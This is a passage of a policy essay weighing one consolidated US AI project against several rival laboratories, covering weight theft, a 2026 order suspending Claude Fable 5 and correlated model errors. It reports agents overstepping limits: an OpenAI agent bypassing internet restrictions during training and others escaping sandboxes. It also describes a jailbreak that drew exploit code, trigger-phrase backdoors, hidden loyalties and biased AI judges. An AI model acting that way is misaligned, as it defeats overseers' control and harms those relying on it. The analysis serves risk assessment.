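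Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI gave a much bleaker account in *America's Superintelligence Project* (April 2025). During an investigation that ended in early 2024, insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher said colleagues joked that theirs was the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because China was probably spying on everything they did. The Harrises said most laboratories had since improved their security, but not enough to stop Chinese operations. They also suggested that Beijing might know more about OpenAI's latest work than Washington did, since American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies.

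The insiders are unnamed, and readers cannot check their claims. The public cases that the Harrises cite include a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets and Chinese hackers who targeted OpenAI's staff with deceptive emails, but none is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. If the insiders are right, though, a risk of 0.1 per laboratory is far too low. If each laboratory's risk is instead 0.9, the chance that at least one of three loses its weights is 0.999, against 0.9 for a single project with the same defences. Cutting the number of laboratories would barely reduce the risk until security improved.

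### Forethought's argument and the replies

Forethought expected a merged project to be better defended, partly because it would have access to the government's best security, but also more heavily attacked. Its researchers Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson were unsure which effect would be larger, but they thought merging was more likely to keep weights from weak thieves than from China. Better security shuts out a small criminal group altogether, but China has the skill to keep trying, and the merger might persuade it to try harder.

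One commenter on their note objected that it compared projects at the same date instead of the same level of ability. A merged project might attract more theft only because its pooled resources had produced a better model. For any given model, the commenter argued, the merged project would offer thieves the same reward and have stronger defences. Davidson replied that China would try harder even if the model were no better, because a US decision to put everything into one project would show Chinese leaders how much AGI mattered. The commenter found that plausible but said it was hardly an incentive in the ordinary sense, and Hadshar and Davidson changed the word to "motivation". The commenter also noted that a merger with the stated aim of making AI safe might send a different signal from one meant to beat China.

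Another commenter asked why earlier attacks would matter, since early models are weaker and less worth having. Hadshar conceded part of the point but worried that the project would have less time to build its defences. She wasn't confident that strong security would be ready before the models became dangerous, with or without a merger.

They also disagreed about size. The commenter thought that one project with the combined resources of three would have less to defend, for example one set of software libraries instead of three. Hadshar answered with an example in which the government merges three laboratories of 100 employees each, then expands the project to 1,000. If every employee is equally likely to leak the weights, independently of the others, and each small laboratory has a 0.1 risk of a leak, then the risk is 0.271 for the three together and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, for the large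 project. To match the three laboratories, the large project would have to make each employee about 70% less likely to leak. State vetting might achieve that, although the Army's vetting at Los Alamos let in at least four spies.

The main dispute was whether the state could protect several projects as well as one. A critic of the note argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Hadshar replied that each project has to be secure *enough*, even if a single project could be more secure. She expected that the US government could provide SL4, and perhaps SL5, security for two to five projects. She gave no evidence for that estimate, and nobody in the exchange gave evidence against it.

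Even if she is right, several equally secure stores carry more total risk than one. If government security cuts the risk of theft at each project to 0.02, five independent projects have a 0.096 chance of at least one theft. That is nearly five times the risk of one project with the same protection, but slightly below the 0.1 risk of a single laboratory without it. A government that could secure five projects this well might reasonably accept the extra risk to have five lines of models, but it would have a much stronger reason to merge them if it could secure only one.

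### Tampering and the loss of a clean copy

Tampering can do more damage than theft if it goes unnoticed, because the owner keeps using the altered model. An attacker might retrain the model slightly so that it behaves normally until it sees a certain phrase, then writes insecure code or ignores a rival's hacking. In a consolidated project, that model could be writing code for every government agency and producing training data for its successors. Someone in the chain of command could also order such a change without any break-in.

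Some tampering is easy to detect. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. If the project records the hash when training ends and stores it separately, its staff can later check that nobody has altered the weights. The check can't detect earlier tampering with the training data or code, because the recorded hash is calculated from weights that are already corrupted.

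Attackers could also get in through the hardware. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that American data centres depend on Chinese-made components, some of which could be altered for spying or sabotage, and that moving production to the United States would take years. A national project built from the parts now on sale could have hidden weaknesses from its first day. Separate laboratories buy many of the same parts, so keeping them separate would give little protection against a compromised supplier.

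Separate laboratories are more useful when the attacker has altered only one company's model. Engineers could give several companies' models the same tasks and investigate where one behaves differently, although they might never use the phrase that triggers the hidden behaviour. The most thorough way to deal with a source that might be false is to redo the work, as Khariton's team did. A consolidated project could do the same by having a second team train a model from separately stored data, but this would use a large part of the project's compute on a model it might never need.

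### Whether a merger invites sabotage

Sabotage, unlike theft, favors separate laboratories, because an attacker has to disable all of them. On the earlier figures, three independent laboratories face a hundredth of the risk that a single project does. But some attacks would affect all three at once. Forethought suggested that China might respond to a merger by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Three laboratories that all depend on those factories would be no better protected against a blockade than one.

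Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an open bid for dominance would provoke sabotage. They reasoned that if one state is about to build superintelligence, its rivals must fear either that it will succeed and dominate them or that it will lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either outcome could threaten the rivals' survival, so they would rather stop the project than wait. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then physically attack data centres if those failed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and thought it already described relations between the AI powers. They criticised proposals for an AI Manhattan Project for assuming that rivals will put up with being overtaken.

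The argument depends on rivals being able to tell when a project is close to success, which is hard when much of the progress is in software. It also applies without a merger, since three private laboratories with government contracts and a publicly declared aim of beating China could alarm Beijing just as much. But a merger would make that aim more obvious and leave an attacker with fewer targets.

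The Soviet response to the Manhattan Project gives this theory only limited support. Stalin's government knew about the project for years and spied on it, but is not known to have tried to sabotage it. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned his own small effort into a crash programme. This fits a prediction of sabotage less well than it fits Forethought's prediction that China would speed up after an American merger. But the Soviet Union was an ally of the United States until the end of the war, and cyberattacks were not yet possible.

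Spying and sabotage could also be parts of one operation. The Harrises describe a scenario, drawn from their interviews with national security professionals, in which China waits until an American laboratory is close to superintelligence, copies what it needs, and then quietly disrupts the laboratory's work while Chinese companies finish building superintelligence. One successful intrusion into a consolidated project could be enough for both steps, but if there were three laboratories of similar ability, China would have to get into all of them, because any it missed would carry on.

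Backups make this harder for the saboteur, but an ordinary backup is also one more copy to steal. A project can reduce this trade-off by encrypting the backup and splitting the key among five sites, so that any three can rebuild the key but two cannot. If a thief has an independent 0.1 chance of getting the share at each site, the chance of getting at least three is about 0.9%. If each site also has an independent 0.1 chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing too many shares to rebuild the key is the same. This protects only the stored copy, because a model in use has to be decrypted on the chips that run it. If an attack has destroyed the project's main data centre, the restored weights will also need somewhere else to run.

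## One chain of command: the US order that suspended Claude Fable 5

A laboratory can lose the use of its weights without being attacked if someone in authority orders it to switch the model off. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its newest and most capable models, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, and the government lifted the order after 18 days.

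### From Amazon's report to Lutnick's letter

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned launch several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

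On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes a senior White House official describing this as "begging them". But an Anthropic source told Axios that a call at 1 p.m. on Friday gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

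Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Dario Amodei that day "at the direction of President Trump". Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody. Amodei rang Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

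### How strong the evidence was

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

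Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had only asked the kind of questions software defenders normally ask. Other security experts told the administration in an open letter that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

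Fortune (2026) reported that officials still thought the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. They also had a reason to treat Fable 5 differently from GPT-5.5. Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. If a small gap in those safeguards suggested larger ones, it therefore mattered more than the same gap in a weaker model. The UK's AI Security Institute had separately reported progress towards a much broader bypass, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

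The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon found, but it doesn't settle whether the order was a mistake, because the government has not published its own tests. Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's assessment of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. When the committee pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

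### Stretching export law to cover a chatbot

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. He wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

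Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two doubts about this. The regulation concerns a defined set of countries, but the order covered every foreign national. It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department has previously classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign company can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, but the rules do not normally count a merely possible transfer as an export.

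Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the order's legal basis at least plausible, unlike that of the government's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

An "is informed" letter also requires few approvals. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but Kessler said that a letter of this kind did not need their formal approval and that no interagency review had taken place. Many officials had joined the discussions, but the law did not require Lutnick to convince any of them, and Anthropic had no chance to appeal before the order took effect.

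### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where its co-founder Tom Brown went through the model's behaviour with government specialists. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected the company's first changes as inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

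On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models, share information about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government testing.

OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to more safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

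| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Public | Trusted partners | Not yet released |
| 12–26 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet released |
| 26–30 June | Nobody | Listed US organisations | Vetted partners |
| Early July | Public | Listed organisations, with talks on adding more | Vetted partners |

So the White House held back the newest models of two rival companies at once. The companies had separate staff, weights and training pipelines, but both were subject to the same president. A bad government decision can therefore be a common-cause failure even without a merger.

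The president's decisions could also change quickly. In May, Trump scrapped a planned order that would have subjected AI models to a long government review. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that his chief of staff said the AI adviser David Sacks had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call. Within weeks of dropping that general review, Trump had one company's models taken offline.

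### The same order in a consolidated project

Customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's older models or other companies' products, such as GPT-5.5. The law firm Steptoe advised its clients not to let anything critical depend on a single model. A consolidated project would probably have kept its older models running too, if the order had named only the newest, so its users might not have been much worse off than Anthropic's customers during those 18 days.

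Consolidation would have made a larger difference to the work on new models. OpenAI kept preparing GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's engineers were in Washington. In a consolidated project, the order would have delayed the country's only frontier release, and the ban on foreign nationals would have shut many researchers out of the only frontier model. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on the weights could exclude some of the people needed to fix the fault.

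If Fable 5 was dangerous, an order that stopped everything would have been an advantage. A single project has only one release to stop, so officials don't have to find every laboratory with a similar model and persuade or compel each one to withdraw it. In June, officials left GPT-5.5 alone, and one told Axios that no other model reached the bar set by Mythos. If that judgement was wrong, a dangerous ability was still available from another company.

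A merger would also have made it harder to tell whether the order was justified. Amazon, an outside company with its own researchers, reported the problem, and Anthropic responded by running the same tests on its competitors' models. Anyone could then use those models as a baseline to judge whether Amazon's findings were unusual. In a consolidated project, staff could have compared the new model only with its predecessors or with foreign and open models. They would also have had less reason to challenge the government publicly, since it would have been their employer.

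### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in the months that followed. In August, after the Hugging Face intrusion, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it recounted in *Path to Astra* (2026).

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves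 new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributed that news to the Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, with a restricted version for vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's agent got onto the internet. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first with restricted access.

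If OpenAI's problem came from its own training methods, this was a good result. OpenAI could stop to repair its models while customers bought from competitors, and its earlier carelessness had not spread across the industry. But agents from other companies had also escaped their sandboxes that year. If every company was training models that ignored their limits, OpenAI's caution removed only part of the danger and gave less cautious rivals a chance to overtake it.

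A consolidated project might have been less willing to pause than OpenAI was, because pausing would have halted all of the country's frontier training. Companies that pause fear losing customers, while a national project would fear losing to China. Forethought argued that a merger intended to win that race could make it politically harder to pause at the critical moment. OpenAI paused with competitors close behind it, so commercial pressure does not always prevent caution, but nobody yet knows how a national project would behave.

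### Missed stops and needless stops

Someone deciding whether to halt an AI project can continue when the danger is real (a *missed stop*) or halt when it is not (a *needless stop*). With several laboratories, it is more likely that somebody misses a stop, but with only one, a needless stop is more likely to halt all frontier work.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, that each decision-maker has a 10% chance of missing a real danger. At least one of three independent laboratories then misses it 27.1% of the time. If each decision-maker also has a 10% chance of stopping when there is no danger, a single project needlessly halts all frontier work 10% of the time, while three independent laboratories all stop 0.1% of the time.

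The better arrangement depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm each error does. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *M* the harm from a missed stop and *N* the harm from a needless one. Compared with a single project, three laboratories increase the expected harm from missed stops by 0.171*pM* and reduce the expected harm from needless stops by 0.099(1 − *p*)*N*. The single project therefore does better if *M*/*N* is greater than about 0.58(1 − *p*)/*p*. This means a missed stop has to be more than 11 times as harmful as a needless one if *p* is 5%, and more than 57 times as harmful if *p* is 1%.

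A missed stop could easily exceed those ratios if the model might escape human control or shut down a country's power supply. It would probably fall well short of them if, as Anthropic maintained about Fable 5, the jailbreak gave people nothing they couldn't get from older models. The same structure can therefore be better for one decision and worse for another.

In the calculation, the single project has the same judgement as each laboratory. If the race with China raised the project's chance of a missed stop above 27.1%, it would be worse than three laboratories at avoiding both errors.

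A government that can halt any laboratory can stop one that should have stopped itself, without merging the laboratories. The same power lets it halt all of them needlessly. The US order in June formally applied only to Anthropic's models, but its effect reached other companies. One person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime" and told Axios that companies would now avoid crossing the White House. Kessler told Congress that companies knew his bureau had tools to use against those that ignored the government's voluntary process for releasing models.

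### Exclusive access and hidden loyalties

Besides making errors of judgement, the people at the top of a consolidated project might use its models to take or keep power. Forethought's case against merging rests mainly on this risk. It argued that a project with no competitors could withhold its best models from everyone else without losing business. The project would also be more closely tied to the government, because a president could give it all the attention that would otherwise be divided among several laboratories.

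Whoever controlled the project could also build hidden loyalties into its models, which would behave normally for most users but secretly serve one person or faction. Such a model might help that person avoid an investigation, or write army software that obeys the wrong commander. In a single model lineage, it could also pass the loyalty on to its successors. Forethought thought a single project could probably hide this more easily, because fewer independent people would have the skill to expose it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the same argument about exclusive access and hidden loyalties.

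Rival experts can expose a hidden loyalty only if they can examine the model closely. Rivals missed the faults in Anthropic's and OpenAI's graders because the evidence was in private records. Competing laboratories still help, because an engineer who refuses to build a secret loyalty into a model can leave for one, and people there would understand the accusation. Under a consolidated project, the only employer in frontier AI might be the one making the request.

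More laboratories also mean more executives who could try to seize power. But a model with a hidden loyalty is less useful for a coup if other people have similarly strong models to resist it, so this danger depends heavily on how far ahead the leading laboratory is. Forethought worried that one company might gain a decisive lead even without a merger. It suggested requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute.

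The events of June show that a government can restrict access to the best models even when different companies own them. From 26 June, the only outside organisations with Mythos 5 were those on a list attached to Lutnick's letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners on the same day. The stated purpose was to protect national security, and the government began easing the limits on Anthropic after two weeks. A government with worse motives could use the same method to keep the best models for its allies.

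When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported. The change Anthropic described was a better filter against hacking requests. But a minister could use the same word for training a model to favour the government, and outsiders would need access to the model to tell which had been done.

### Whether Congress and the courts could check a state project

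Supporters of a state project can reply that private companies already hold this power with less accountability. Voters cannot remove Amodei or Altman. Congress could withhold a state project's funding, question its director under oath and set its rules by law. The Senate could confirm its leaders, as Aschenbrenner proposed. The Constitution also limits censorship and unfair treatment by the government, but generally not by private companies.

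On 18 June two House Democrats and two House Republicans responded to the Fable order by sending Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the legal basis, the technical evidence and the name of whoever would decide when access could resume. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires before new controls on an emerging technology. Members of both parties questioned Kessler in July.

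A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. It disputed that using a model over the internet counts as an export, and argued that Fable's answers were information that the government should not restrict. The department lifted the controls a week later, long before a case like this would normally reach a final judgment.

All of this oversight came after Anthropic had switched the models off, and the hearing took place after they had returned. Such a delay may be tolerable when an order wrongly suspends a product for 18 days. Oversight this late would be much less useful against someone using a secret model to seize power, who might need only 18 days to stop judges and legislators from intervening. Forethought asked what would keep a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it was powerful enough, and had not seen a convincing answer.

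Congress and the courts also need to know about an order before they can investigate it. Anthropic published its account of the order within hours, and Bloomberg printed Lutnick's confidential letter four days later. The director of a state project could receive a similar order in a classified memo and would have no customers to notify. A president could also dismiss a director who objected, although protected channels for dissent might help.

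Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wanted Congress to set the standards. A law could require officials who start or stop a frontier model to give written reasons, show the evidence to independent experts and notify Congress. It could apply to both a consolidated project and private companies, but a private company would have a stronger motive to sue if officials ignored it.

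## Whether rival laboratories fail independently

When a catastrophe requires every laboratory to fail, three laboratories are a hundred times as safe as one only if their failures are independent. Nobody can measure the common-cause share, β, for AI catastrophes that have not happened. But researchers have measured how often separately written programs, and separately trained models, fail on the same problems. The oldest of these experiments involved missile-defence software.

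### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers sometimes guard against software faults by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions side by side and taking the majority answer. This method, called N-version programming, promises very high reliability only if the versions fail independently. That assumption was widely accepted until Knight and Leveson (1986) tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

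Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random trials. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs.

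Two programs can fail on the same input by chance, so Knight and Leveson worked out how often that should happen. If program *i* fails on a fraction *p*ᵢ of inputs, and failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇). The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of P₀*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ) over all the programs, and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 126 shared failures in a million inputs, but there were 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 inputs, when their individual failure rates predict about two.

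About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved more than one version. Some of the unshared faults were simple slips, such as typing the wrong array index. The shared ones were mostly subtler and came from gaps in the programmers' mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer once a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them can be 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were simply harder, and the students, when asked, had named much the same parts as the most difficult. The researchers did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

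### The reply from UCLA

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They said that the students who wrote the programs had followed no common development method or formal rules on communication, had tested too little and had worked on too small a problem. Avizienis conjectured that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In his own group's experiment, with six programs in six languages, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

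Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that UCLA's specification was so detailed that it left the programmers little to do differently. Their best evidence was a later experiment led by NASA, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. It used 20 programs from four universities and methods close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, the NASA team's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected independence.

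Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument about independence. But they never claimed that redundancy was useless, and their figures show that it helped. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three failed on about 40. That is more than thirty times the rate that independence predicts, but only a seventeenth of the single program's rate.

A vote of three programs fails if a shared cause strikes all three or if two fail separately. If each program fails with probability *p*, the vote fails with probability about β*p* + 3(1 − β)²*p*², so β can be roughly estimated from measured values of both probabilities, like those above.

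| Programs | One program's failures per million | Vote of three | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 by students, Virginia and Irvine | 700 | 40 | About 0.06 |
| 20 in the NASA experiment | 6,000 | 200 | About 0.02 |
| 48 by AI coding agents, 2026 | 387 | 131 | About 0.34 |

### The same experiment with AI programmers

The last row comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models, including several generations of Claude, GPT and Gemini, in five coding tools, and asked each model for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 trials. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

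Most of the failing programs made the same mistake. The specification refers to the smallest circle that can contain three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too big when the points form an obtuse triangle. Changing the tool made little difference, since 65% of pairs of failing programs from the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools.

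Ron and colleagues nevertheless regard the results as strong evidence for voting, because it cut average failures by two-thirds. This looks too generous, because most of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which produced 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. The other programs failed about 173 times each on average. No group of three failed more than 419 times, so groups without the bad program must have averaged between about 112 and 140 failures, which puts β between 0.65 and 0.81. The students' programs also included one much worse than the rest, but leaving it out raises their β to 0.14 at most.

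A few companies made most of the models, so the 48 programs don't represent 48 laboratories. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex tool failed. Two programs with the circle mistake would have outvoted a correct one from Codex, but anyone comparing the three outputs would have seen that they differed. Some real systems compare outputs instead of voting. In the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much. A cross-check between AI laboratories could work the same way. It would need only one laboratory that did not share the fault, and somebody willing to stop work until the disagreement was explained.

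### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Comparing two models' outputs doesn't reveal an error when both are wrong in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often that happens, using 71 models from Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 mostly open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Each leaderboard had more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, the study counted how often both chose the same wrong answer among the questions that both got wrong.

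When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random choice among them would produce a match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the models matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

On Hugging Face, having the same developer raised the match rate by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Kim and colleagues estimate that when two HELM models of average accuracy both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. The leading laboratories all build very accurate models,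 so this weakens the case for relying on the differences between them. However, the newest models in the study date from late 2024, and errors in the answer key could produce the same pattern, because two models that both gave the true answer would be counted as sharing a mistake, and this would happen most often to the best models.

Later work has found much the same with other kinds of question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The best single model did better than the vote, at 90.5%.

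*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar result for twelve models writing code for 224 problems. Voting among models brought less than half the benefit expected if they failed independently, and no combination beat the best single model. Mixing different models still worked better than using one model several times. For routine accuracy, a country might therefore do as well with one excellent model as with several rival models combined.

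Small models also made correlated errors when asked for rough numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. By the formula used earlier for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, 30 estimates with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than across families, so using models from different families added little independence.

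### Models that judge models like themselves

A laboratory would probably use its own models to inspect a rival's, because people could not read all the output. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model fairly judges other models that make the same mistakes it does.

They first needed a measure of similarity that accuracy does not distort. Two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common. Their measure, CAPA, compares the agreement observed between two models, *o*, with the agreement *e* expected from two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their wrong answers evenly:

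CAPA = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so *e*, the agreement expected by chance, is about 0.653. If the two models agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is about 0.42, where 0 would mean no more agreement than chance and 1 complete agreement. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects how confident the models are.

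Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 others, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because good judges resemble other good models. But the link remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a large Llama model made by Meta. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

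The study also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, rival laboratories' models will become worse judges of each other just as people come to depend more on AI judges. The study shows only a correlation, though, and it used multiple-choice tests. Judges looking for signs of sabotage in another model's logs might behave differently.

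### Whether hard questions explain the shared errors

Models may share some errors simply because certain questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. On HELM, most of the correlation between models disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. Garg also worked on the 2025 study, so the reanalysis partly corrects his own result.

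This doesn't establish that the HELM models are independent, however. Difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects simply look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models, which seemed almost uncorrelated until they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible statistical model can account for any correlation. On the more varied Hugging Face data, they found two clusters of models that matched who had built them and how, rather than subjects such as mathematics or reading. They concluded that at least some of the similarity there was real.

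The risk that every laboratory fails depends little on which explanation is right. Suppose a laboratory has a 55% chance of failing on one problem in ten and a 5% chance on the rest, for an average of 10%. Three laboratories working separately would all fail with probability 0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³, or about 0.017. That is about 17 times the 0.001 probability if each laboratory had a 10% chance of failing on every problem. If aligning a very capable model is one of the hard problems, separate laboratories may all get it wrong without copying from each other.

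The right response depends on why laboratories fail together. A second laboratory with different data and methods can remove a shared blind spot, but it can't make a hard problem easy. If they fail together because the problem is hard, a merger would do no harm in that respect, and pooling the best researchers might help.

### What rival laboratories have in common

The most obvious shared cause of failure is training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that AI companies train on overlapping public text and test their models on the same benchmarks, and concludes that "vendor labels are weak evidence of independence". It cites a study in which nine models from several companies made broadly the same coding errors. This is consistent with shared data causing shared mistakes, but no one has tested that explanation by training leading models on entirely different data.

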